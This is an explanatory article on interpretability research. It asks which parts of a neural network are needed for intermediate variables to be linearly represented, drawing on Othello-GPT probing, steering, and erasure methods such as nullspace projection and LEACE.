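# Which parts of a neural network are needed for linearly represented intermediate variables?

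## What is a linearly represented intermediate variable?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, which the next layer takes as its input. In these layers, the network may compute intermediate variables, which are quantities that appear in neither the input nor the output, like the running total a person keeps when adding up a bill. A network represents such a variable linearly if a fixed direction in activation space, or a fixed subspace of a few dimensions, encodes its value. This means that a weighted sum of the activations gives the value, and moving the activations along the direction changes it.

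The standard example comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips every opposing disc it traps in a straight line between two of the mover's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, receives only the list of squares played so far and predicts the next one. Its training data contains no description of the board, the disc colours or the rules. Yet its top prediction is illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory of past games does not explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

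In Othello, the legal moves depend on who owns which disc, and a single move can flip discs on the far side of the board. The state of the board is therefore a natural candidate for an intermediate variable. Finding out whether Othello-GPT computes it, and in what form, requires examining the model's activations.

### Probing for the board

The usual tool is a linear probe. The researcher freezes the network, records its activation vector $x$ at some layer over many games, and trains a small classifier to predict the state of one square:

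$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

Here $W$ has one row of weights for each possible state, and softmax turns the three resulting scores into probabilities. A full set of probes covers all 64 squares. Since the probe can only take weighted sums, good performance on held-out games suggests that the network has already done the nonlinear computation needed to work out the board. A nonlinear probe, $\mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x))$, has an extra layer in which ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This layer lets it find information that a linear probe would miss, but the probe may then be doing some of the computation itself. In the extreme case, a probe could read the moves from the activations and work out the board from them.

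Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty. The error rate of their linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with 27% to 29% on an untrained network, so training the network helped these probes only slightly. Nonlinear probes got down to 1.7% on the trained network but stayed near 26% on an untrained one, so their low error is unlikely to come from the probe alone. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

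Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned that conclusion by changing the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, they took the same trained network and labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives their probes' accuracy in per cent, with the eight layers numbered 0 to 7.

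| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, a linear probe does slightly better than the nonlinear probe did with the old ones. The 75% in the table's first row is harder to interpret. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw probe score is meaningful only when compared with a floor, the score achievable from simple facts about the input. As a rough comparison of this kind, the linear colour probes of 2022 were right 71% to 73% of the time on the untrained network, so most of the 75% does not come from training.

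### Why colour fails and ownership works

The reason is a small piece of algebra. For an occupied square, let $s = +1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $s = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t = +1$ if black is about to move and $t = -1$ if white is. The colour of the disc is then the product

$$c = s \cdot t$$

with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. Suppose the activations carry $s$ along one direction and $t$ along another. Anything that a linear probe can extract from these two has the form $f(s,t) = \alpha s + \beta t + \gamma$. A black disc corresponds to $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, and a white disc to $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$. But

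$$f(1,1) + f(-1,-1) = 2\gamma = f(1,-1) + f(-1,1)$$

so $f$ cannot be positive for both black cases and negative for both white ones. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, the textbook case of something a linear classifier cannot do. One hidden layer solves it easily, since $s \cdot t = |s+t| - 1$ and two ReLU units make an absolute value. The nonlinear probe of 2022 had probably found $s$ and $t$ and multiplied them, which is what Nanda conjectured.

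A network could still store colour linearly by computing the product and giving it its own direction. The probes show that Othello-GPT mostly does not do this. It does not need to, because the rules are symmetric, so swapping the colours of all the discs turns white's legal moves into black's.

Nanda also checked this directly in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the post that first reported the finding, by training a linear probe for colour only on positions where the same player was to move. With $t$ fixed, colour and ownership are the same variable up to a sign, and the probe became almost perfect. It also worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once Nanda flipped its output. The clue had been a neuron in layer 5 that fired for one arrangement of two discs on odd moves and for the same arrangement with colours reversed on even moves. By Nanda's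 account, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the underlying representation was linear, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

### The parts of a transformer block

Othello-GPT is small, with about 25 million parameters, but it has the standard parts. It keeps one activation vector for each move in the sequence, in this case a vector of 512 numbers, and passes these vectors through eight blocks in turn. Write $x_t$ for the vector at position $t$ when it enters a block. Leaving out constant terms, the block computes

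$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \sum_h W_O^h W_V^h \sum_{s \le t} a^h_{t,s}\, N(x_s)$$

$$x'_t = \tilde{x}_t + W_2\, \sigma\big(W_1 N(\tilde{x}_t)\big)$$

and after the last block the network produces its scores for the next move with

$$\text{scores}_t = W_U\, N(x_t).$$

The first line is attention. Each attention head $h$ takes a weighted average over the current and earlier positions and passes it through two matrices. The weights $a^h_{t,s}$ come from a softmax over the match between position $t$ and each position $s$, so they depend nonlinearly on the input. Once the weights are fixed, the rest of the head is linear. Attention is the only part of the block that moves information between positions.

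The second line is the MLP, or feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. A matrix $W_1$ expands the vector, a nonlinear activation function $\sigma$ transforms each number, and a second matrix returns the vector to its original size. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) studies rule violations in Othello-GPT and obtains 99.4% from a linear ownership probe at layer 5. It lists an MLP width of 2,048 and the activation function GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU.

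$N$ is normalization, which in Othello-GPT is LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, common in newer language models, doesn't subtract the mean. The output is a linear readout because the unembedding matrix $W_U$ computes each move's score as a weighted sum of the entries of the normalized final vector.

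That leaves the bare $x_t$ and $\tilde{x}_t$ at the start of each right-hand side. These are the residual connections. Because every part adds its output to the vector and never replaces it, the vector after the last block is simply a sum:

$$x_t^{\text{final}} = x_t^{\text{start}} + \sum_{\text{blocks}} (\text{attention output} + \text{MLP output})$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Whatever an early block adds along a direction remains there many blocks later unless another part cancels it. Any weighted sum of the final vector's entries splits exactly into one contribution from each part, which makes linear representations convenient to trace.

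Nanda and colleagues used this to work out how Othello-GPT represents empty squares. A square stops being empty once somebody plays on it, so tracking which squares are empty doesn't require tracking flips. For each of the 60 playable squares, they compared the vector that a first-layer attention head writes for a move there with the probe's "empty" direction. The average cosine similarity was −0.86, so the two point in nearly opposite directions. A probe for whether a square is empty or occupied scored 76.8% before the first attention layer and 98.9% right after it, before the first MLP. They also found heads that attend only to the current player's moves and heads that attend only to the opponent's, which is consistent with the model encoding pieces by which of the two players owns them.

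### Changing a variable along its direction

A probe finds a correlation, so it can read a variable from the activations even if that variable plays no part in the prediction. The definition of linear representation used here therefore also requires that the variable can be controlled through its direction. Researchers usually test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as it would if the variable had changed.

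Li and colleagues had already edited the board in 2022, but through their nonlinear probe, by adjusting the activations with repeated steps of gradient descent until the probe reported a different board. Nanda and colleagues needed one addition per layer,

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, p_d$$

where $p_d$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. In 1,000 test positions they compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Without any edit the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average. Flipping a disc by adding a direction brought this down to 0.10, against 0.12 for the gradient method. Erasing a disc brought it from 2.73 to 0.02. That is strong evidence that later layers use these directions.

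The edit worked only if it covered enough layers. Two proposed explanations are that the residual stream still holds what earlier blocks wrote about the old board, and that later layers may undo the edit. From around the thirtieth move, the network often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right, so it cannot be relying on the board alone. Editing the board representation this late in the game still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

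The network also has an intermediate variable for which discs the latest move flipped. A linear probe can detect these discs at layer 5 with an F1 score (a measure that balances misses against false alarms) of about 97%. Subtracting the "flipped" direction cuts the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, which is a clear effect but weaker than the one for the board.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the linear code also appears in single-layer transformers, and *MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear ownership probes also work in transformers trained on a mixture of Othello variants with different rules. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends the result to the widest range of models, training seven transformers on the game: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of synthetic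 games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time.

They tested the internal representations by looking for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's and measuring how well the two then matched, rather than by probing for "mine" and "yours". On synthetic games, with paired examples to learn the map from, the cosine similarity ranged from 74% for LLaMA-2 and Mistral to 93% for GPT-2 and Bart. If a linear map relates two models well, a variable that is linear in one should be roughly linear in the other, so this is encouraging but indirect evidence. However, the models compared had been trained on only 20,000 games each, and between 27% and 38% of their predictions on synthetic games were still illegal. Their similarity may have less to do with the board than the headline suggests.

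### The linear representation hypothesis

Othello-GPT became a test case for the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), the much more general claim that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. "Feature" loosely means anything the network encodes, including intermediate variables. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, traced the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 1976 cognitive science paper about people picturing numbers along a line. Its use in machine learning grew rapidly after 2022, and by December 2025 they counted 612 papers that use it, 447 of them from that year. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and do not test it.

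Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes two forms of the claim that networks represent features as directions. In the weak form, they represent some or many features this way, and in the strong form, all or the vast majority. Smith considers the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because even many examples of linear features don't show what else a network does. He adds that a feature need not be a property of the input that a person would recognise. A network might store something like a loop counter, which has meaning only within the procedure that uses it, and researchers would be unlikely to think of training a probe for it.

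The strong form can be refuted, and some features contradict it, such as the circular codes that some language models use for days of the week. As Lee and colleagues observe, no counterexample can refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that the feature was not among the "some". Whether a feature counts as linear can also depend on how it is labelled. In 2022 the Othello board looked like evidence against the hypothesis, but a change of labels turned it into a leading example in favour. The new labels were a good choice, and the steering results support them. But Nanda and colleagues also ask how to interpret a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. It is either a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second may be the more natural description if the network is computing gravity.

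*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of "linear". In the subspace sense, pairs that differ only in one concept differ by parallel vectors, so "queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man". In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept's value. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes that concept without changing others.

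They then prove links between the three for a model that ends in a linear readout and a softmax. Let $\lambda(x)$ be the final vector for the context $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ the unembedding vector for the word $y$, so that the probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))$. Compare two words $y_1$ and $y_0$ that differ only in the concept. The normalizing term cancels:

$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0)\big)$$

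If all such differences are parallel, which is the subspace sense, then one direction gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a positive factor, and this is a linear measurement. A companion theorem covers intervention, using a second direction in the space of the context vectors. The two directions are generally different arrays of numbers, but Park and colleagues construct an inner product, a rule for measuring angles, under which they coincide.

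Reading a variable and steering it can require different vectors. Let an activation be $x = s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are not at right angles. Changing $s_1$ alone requires adding a multiple of $v_1$, but reading $s_1$ alone requires a weight vector at right angles to $v_2$, which $v_1$ is not. More generally, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if a change of coordinates multiplies activations by a matrix $A$, it also multiplies steering vectors by $A$, but it multiplies probe weights by the inverse transpose of $A$. The mathematics therefore did not guarantee that the probe's own weights would work as steering vectors in Othello-GPT, and their success was a finding about that network. Yao and colleagues also note that a linear feature can take up more than one dimension. For example, a square on the Othello board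 has three possible states, which need two directions, one separating empty from occupied and one separating "mine" from "yours".

The theorems concern the vector just before the unembedding, and Lee and colleagues stress that they don't formally cover earlier layers. But intermediate variables are mostly in earlier layers, which is also where experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure. The survey lists this mismatch as an open problem.

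It proposes testing specific claims instead of asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. A testable claim has to specify a model, a layer, a feature, a dataset and the amount of error allowed. It should also specify whether it concerns formation (a linear map can recover the feature from the activations) or use (changing the representation changes the output accordingly). The Othello result easily meets this standard. At layer 4 of Othello-GPT, over random legal games, a linear map recovers ownership with about 1% error, and steering along the map's directions changes the predicted moves. The same claim about colour is false for the same network, layer and games.

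Of those four items, the model leaves the most unstated. Othello-GPT combines residual connections, attention, MLPs with GELU, LayerNorm and a linear unembedding, and the seven models of 2025 have closely related parts. Nanda and colleagues suggested that linear codes may arise because a matrix multiplication can easily pick out a different set of linear features for each neuron, but they left a full explanation to others. If that is the whole reason, almost any network built from matrices should have linear codes, with or without a residual stream. The main cause could also be the additive stream or the pressure from a linear readout. So the question is which of these parts a network needs to represent its intermediate variables linearly, and whether the linear representation hypothesis depends on the residual stream of transformers in particular.

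## How can an experiment show that a component is necessary?

Suppose a researcher retrains Othello-GPT without its MLPs and finds that a linear probe can no longer read who owns each disc. It may be that no setting of the remaining weights computes ownership, or that suitable weights exist but training did not find them. The network may also have learned to compute ownership but encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read. In each case one could say that MLPs are necessary for a linear representation of the board, but only the third case bears on the linear representation hypothesis, because in the first two the network doesn't compute ownership at all.

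Three accuracies help to tell these cases apart.

| Without the component, the network | Task accuracy | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| computes the variable and encodes it linearly | high | high | high |
| cannot compute the variable | low | near floor | near floor |
| could compute it but does not learn to | low | near floor | near floor |
| computes it but encodes it nonlinearly | high | low | high |

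Accuracy alone can't distinguish a network that is unable to compute a variable from one that hasn't learned to. That distinction requires a proof that the network can't compute it, or hand-built weights showing that it can. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reviews several impossibility proofs for parity, which is whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. Linear recurrent networks can't compute parity if their update has only positive eigenvalues, which let it stretch or shrink the state but not flip its sign. Attention of a fixed size can't compute parity for strings of every length. Yet a linear probe reads parity with 99.9% accuracy from Jiang's four-layer transformer, which was trained on strings of 40 symbols. A claim that a network can't compute something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

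High task accuracy doesn't guarantee that the expected variable exists. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute $a^2 - b^2$ modulo 113. The network could square both numbers or multiply $a+b$ by $a-b$. Probes found $a^2$ and $-b^2$ almost perfectly but found no evidence of the sum or the difference. A researcher who had looked only for the sum and the difference might have attributed their absence to the architecture, when the network had used the other method.

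The nonlinear probe is the least reliable of the three measurements because it may do the computation itself. In another experiment by Lepori and colleagues, a network received three numbers and a label for one of two tasks. One task required the remainders of $a$ and $b$, and the other those of $a$ and $c$. Nonlinear probes recovered the remainder that was irrelevant to the current task, but linear probes generally did not. By the table, that remainder would count as a nonlinearly encoded variable, even though the network did not need it. Comparison with an untrained network, as in the first Othello study, guards against this mistake.

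The results also depend on which layer is probed. At the layers where Jiang's variables became readable, nonlinear probes beat linear ones by at most 0.75 percentage points. In the first layer of one network the gap was 6 points, and it closed in later layers.

### Retraining without a part, or switching it off

Removing a component and retraining the network lets every remaining part adapt. If a linear code still forms, the component was not necessary, at least for that task and size of network. If no linear code forms, the component may have been necessary, but training may instead have become unstable or needed more steps or a different learning rate. The new network may also have fewer parameters, and correcting for that can introduce another difference. Jiang, for example, added a gate to a transformer and narrowed the MLPs from 512 to 384 units to keep the total size roughly constant.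 Because both changed, Jiang does not attribute the variant's results to the gate.

Deletion at inference avoids these problems because the weights don't change, but the later layers receive inputs unlike any they had in training. *BASED-XAI* (2022) quotes an argument by Hooker and colleagues that if input features are deleted without retraining, one can't tell whether performance fell because the features were informative or because the inputs had become unlike the training data. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) draws a similar distinction for components inside a network. Setting a component's output to zero or to its average removes information, but it also inserts a value that may conflict with what the rest of the network carries. The paper calls this second effect spoofing.

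*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push activations away from their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later behaviour, but it can activate normally dormant pathways.

Deleting a component from a trained network can show that this particular network relies on it. To test whether a linear code can form without the component, researchers need to retrain the network without it, preferably with several random seeds and a reasonable search for training settings that work. Residual connections are an extreme example of why deletion isn't enough. If someone switches off the connection around an MLP in a trained transformer, the next block receives only the MLP's output, without the running total it learned to use. The network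 would probably fail whether or not that connection had anything to do with linear codes.

### Why deleting a probe's direction is not enough

A cheaper experiment leaves the architecture alone and deletes only the direction that a probe has found. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, each activation vector $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

Jiang argues that deleting a probe's direction doesn't establish whether the network needs the variable, although researchers often take a large fall in task accuracy as evidence that it does and no fall as evidence that it doesn't. In Jiang's two-dimensional example, $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the network stores it twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe happens to use the first coordinate. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate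 with no loss. Task accuracy collapses if the later layers use the first coordinate and doesn't change if they use the second. Since $y$ is still available in both cases, neither result shows whether the network could do the task without it.

The same thing happened in trained networks. Jiang used three tasks: parity, the running product of a series of permutations, and the nesting depth of a string of brackets. The networks included transformers, older recurrent networks and Mamba, a state-space model that replaces attention with a recurrent state updated linearly. After Jiang deleted one probe direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, the deletion reduced the networks' task accuracy by close to a third, even though the refitted probe was as accurate as the original.

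The main mistake is deleting the wrong direction, rather than deleting only one. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the variable. In the example, the averages for $y = 1$ and $y = -1$ are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Deleting the first coordinate leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which still differ. Deleting the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ sends both averages to $(0,0)$, so this one deletion is enough to stop linear classifiers from predicting $y$ better than a constant guess.

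Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found the same in word vectors. They removed gender with one deletion along the difference between the averages, while the usual method of deleting one classifier's direction after another needed 10 to 15 deletions. A probe's weights may not point along that difference because, as explained earlier, reading a variable and changing it can require different vectors.

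### Erasing the whole variable

That usual method is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weight matrix $W$, to predict the variable from the activations.
2. Project every activation onto the nullspace of $W$, the set of vectors for which $Wx = 0$. This deletes all the directions that the classifier used.
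3. Train a new classifier on what remains and delete its directions as well.
4. Stop when no new classifier beats always guessing the most common value.
5. Combine the deletions into a single projection matrix $P$, which turns each activation $x$ into $Px$.

The method takes two rounds on $h = (y,y)$ with a probe on the first coordinate, and ends at $(0,0)$. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used erasure to test whether a language model uses a variable, by erasing the variable while the model runs and measuring the change in its predictions. Deleting many directions does damage in itself, so the result should be compared with the effect of deleting random subspaces of the same dimension.

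Jiang reports the damage as a share of the accuracy that the network had above chance:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy after deletion}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

In the small networks, deleting a single probe direction had lowered performance by at most 4.9% on parity and permutations. Erasure lowered it by between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces lowered it by at most 0.039. Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained language models on parity. Erasure lowered performance by 0.71 in the transformer Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. These erasures were incomplete. Across parity and brackets, removing up to 256 directions reduced a refitted probe to chance in only 4 of 16 runs, so Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds.

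These results clearly show that an experiment that deletes only one direction can miss a large effect. They are weaker evidence about intermediate variables, because the variable Jiang erased was the one the networks had learned to output. In the pretrained models, the parity erasures also came late, in the last three of Pythia's 12 layers and the last two of Mamba's 24. Removing parity just before the output should ruin the answers of any network that must output parity. The small transformer on the bracket task is more informative, because the erasure came after the first of its four layers. Deleting 32 directions still lowered the score by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions.

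One small Mamba network doesn't fit the pattern. After Jiang deleted 23 directions from its last layer, a refitted parity probe scored 51.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance, yet the network still solved the task. Only the output head and any final normalization come after that layer. They may have recovered parity from a nonlinear encoding, or the refitted probe may have missed a weak linear one.

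Erasing linear information about a variable often leaves nonlinear information about it. Ravfogel and colleagues reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from word vectors from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. A network with nonlinear layers might therefore be able to use what remains.

Erasure can also remove too much. To erase parts of speech from one layer of BERT, a transformer language model, *LEACE* ran 20 rounds of nullspace projection, which deleted 360 dimensions without fully removing the variable. The paper's own method, also called LEACE, makes the average activations equal for every value of the variable while changing the activations as little as possible, and it needed to delete only 17 dimensions. The damage to BERT's predictions peaked at layer 6 with nullspace projection and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the choice of erasure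 method changed the apparent location of the variable. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that for a variable with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction, after rescaling the activations to have equal variance in all directions. Parity has two values, so Jiang could have deleted far fewer dimensions.

Researchers can also erase a variable from every layer. Since a change at one layer alters the inputs to the next, *LEACE* fits the erasers in order, from the first layer to the last. Erasing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random deletions left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

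The probe and the deletion must act on the same activation vector, whichever eraser is used. Mistakes are easy to make when comparing architectures. The code for a Mamba block returns two vectors, the block's new output and the running total from before that output. The residual stream after the block is their sum. A researcher who probes the running total alone but edits the sum is comparing vectors one block apart. Jiang measured the relative difference between these vectors at 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end. A similar mistake is possible with some transformer code, because the last vector it returns has already passed through the final normalization.

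### Finding the weights that compute a variable

Even a perfect erasure of a variable can give a misleading answer, because it may also remove other information. Lepori and colleagues demonstrated this with a network trained to compute $a^2 + b$ modulo 113. The network doesn't need $b^2$ for this task, but a linear probe predicted $b^2$ with 100% accuracy. A linear probe can predict any function of $b$ if each of the 113 possible values of $b$ has its own independent direction. Erasing $b^2$ with LEACE damaged the network's answers even though the network doesn't use $b^2$, because the erasure also removed information about $b$ itself.

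Their alternative, circuit probing, looks for weights that compute the variable. It freezes the network and learns a mask that keeps some neurons in one attention or MLP layer and switches off the rest. Training adjusts the mask so that the layer's outputs are close together when the variable has the same value and far apart when it doesn't. It also penalizes each neuron the mask keeps. To test the result, the researchers store one output for each value and classify new outputs by the nearest stored one. They then switch off the selected neurons in the full network and check whether its behaviour changes.

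On $b^2$, circuit probing scored 54.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Chance is 50% because two different values of $b$ usually have the same square modulo 113. A network that represents only $b$ represents those two values differently, so one stored example matches only half the cases. In the network with three inputs, circuit probing identified neurons for the variable that only the first task needed. Switching them off cut accuracy to 3.2% on that task but only to 28.1% on the other. Erasure with LEACE left accuracy below 3% on both tasks.

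According to Lepori and colleagues, failing to find a circuit with circuit probing can't yet show that a real model does not compute something. In GPT-2 Small, a language model, they found a circuit in layer 6 for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, but they found none for the same agreement task in the larger GPT-2 Medium. Switching off a circuit can also mislead, because other computations may use the same neurons. The "circuit" for $b^2$ did not compute $b^2$, but switching it off still destroyed the network's performance. Circuit probing also assumes that each layer adds its output to a residual stream, so researchers would have to adapt it for networks that lack one.

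### Deletion in different places

The effect of a deletion can also depend on where in the block it happens. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, a network must find the most recent one still open. Unlike in Jiang's task, nesting depth is a true intermediate variable here, because the networks never have to output it.

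Linear probes could partly read the depth of nesting and the distance between brackets in the syntax tree. The depth probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true depth. Deleting these directions from the residual stream had almost no effect. Deleting a two-dimensional subspace for distance did not measurably reduce accuracy, while deleting a random subspace of the same size reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.197. By contrast, in harder versions of the task, blocking attention to the one correct opening bracket reduced accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking attention to a random position.

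Sharma and colleagues then deleted the probes' directions inside the attention calculation. An attention head multiplies each position's vector by one matrix to get a query, $q = W_Q h$, and by another to get a key, $k = W_K h$. The match between a query and a key is $q \cdot k$. The researchers passed the probes' directions through both matrices and removed the results from the queries and keys. Attention to the correct bracket started at about 0.98 and fell by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89 with subspaces of 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. They conclude that the network does use these directions to decide where to attend.

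The contrast is suggestive, but the two deletions differ in the outcome measured (accuracy in one case, attention in the other) as well as in location. The probes also came from the output of the final block, after attention had already found the matching bracket. A deletion there is too late to affect the search, so a small effect is to be expected. Jiang's objection also applies, because the lack of an effect shows little unless a refitted probe fails too.

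Different training runs can also produce different solutions. One network in the study reached similar accuracy to the others but did the search in its first layer instead of its second. A part can therefore be necessary to one trained network but not to the architecture.

### Which representations count as the same?

Queries and keys raise a further problem, because the same network can be described with different queries and keys. Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation must say which changes to the activations merely change the description. In standard attention, replacing $W_Q$ by $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $\Lambda^{-\top} W_K$, for any invertible matrix $\Lambda$, is such a change, because every dot product $q \cdot k$ stays the same, and so does everything the network computes.

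Angles between keys do not stay the same. For example, the keys $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are at right angles. If we triple the first coordinate of every key and divide the first coordinate of every query by three, these keys become $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, but the residual stream and the network's outputs don't change. The deletion in query and key space has the same weakness, because it removes components at right angles to a subspace, and which directions are at right angles there depends on the choice of $\Lambda$. Both the angles and the deletion results could therefore differ in another network that computes exactly the same function.

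Yao and colleagues classify common measurements by which transformations leave them unchanged. Any invertible linear map preserves the dimension of a subspace and the existence of a perfect linear probe. Cosines stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, and lengths only under rotations and reflections. Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights and that its angles are real facts about it, but say that a researcher who wants to draw a more general conclusion must show that the angles are stable across training runs.

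This affects a measure that compares directions across contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, call it the abstraction score. Suppose a network sees squares and circles, each either red or blue. Subtract the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares to get $u_{\text{red}}$, and do the same for blue shapes to get $u_{\text{blue}}$. The score for shape is their cosine similarity:

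$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}} \cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\|u_{\text{red}}\|\,\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}$$

For example, let the averages be $(3,1)$ for red squares, $(-3,-1)$ for red circles, $(3,-1)$ for blue squares and $(-3,1)$ for blue circles. Then $u_{\text{red}} = (6,2)$ and $u_{\text{blue}} = (6,-2)$, so

$$\alpha = \frac{36 - 4}{40} = 0.8.$$

The first coordinate encodes shape in the same way for both colours. The second encodes a combination of shape and colour, so its sign for a given shape reverses when the colour changes. Without the second coordinate, the score would be 1, which matches Park and colleagues' formal definition of a linear concept.

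A score below 1 doesn't mean that a linear probe must fail. If the activations stay close to these averages, a probe on the first coordinate identifies every shape correctly. The score matters when a probe has to transfer from one context to another. For a probe whose weights point along $u_{\text{red}}$, Yang and colleagues estimate the error on blue shapes as

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

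where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the spread of the blue shapes' scores on the probe. If $\|u_{\text{blue}}\|/2\sigma = 2$, the error is about 2.3% when $\alpha = 1$, 5.5% when $\alpha = 0.8$ and 50% when $\alpha = 0$.

Disc colour in Othello-GPT, by contrast, should have an abstraction score near $-1$, because its direction reverses with every turn, as Nanda's flipped probe suggested.

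## What happens when residual connections are weakened or removed?

A common explanation is that residual connections, also called skip connections, make representations linear because layers only add to the residual stream, and addition is a linear operation. If so, linear representations should weaken or disappear without these connections.

John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, rejects this argument in a note called *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Write the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers side by side as the columns of a matrix $\mathcal{H}$. In a network with skip connections, the final vector is

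$$x_{\text{final}} = \mathcal{H}\,(1, 1, \dots, 1, 1)^\top$$

and in a network without them it is

$$x_{\text{final}} = \mathcal{H}\,(0, 0, \dots, 0, 1)^\top.$$

Both are linear in the layers' outputs, but those outputs depend nonlinearly on the input and on each other. Linearity in the outputs doesn't make a residual network more linear than other networks, since they have the same property.

Steering shows why this matters. Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream after layer $q$. If $x_j$ is the input to layer $j$, $f_j$ is what that layer computes, and primes mark the values after the edit, then

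$$x'_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{final}} + v + \sum_{j>q}\big(f_j(x'_j) - f_j(x_j)\big).$$

The vector $v$ reaches the end of the network, but adding it may also change the output of every later layer, and nothing in the architecture keeps those changes small or proportional to $v$. A later layer could even add $-v$ and cancel the edit. Hewitt concludes that researchers should judge steering by its results, not justify it by the architecture. The note's argument is compatible with a weaker claim, that skip connections make it easier for training to find functions in which additive edits work well, but only experiments can settle whether this is true.

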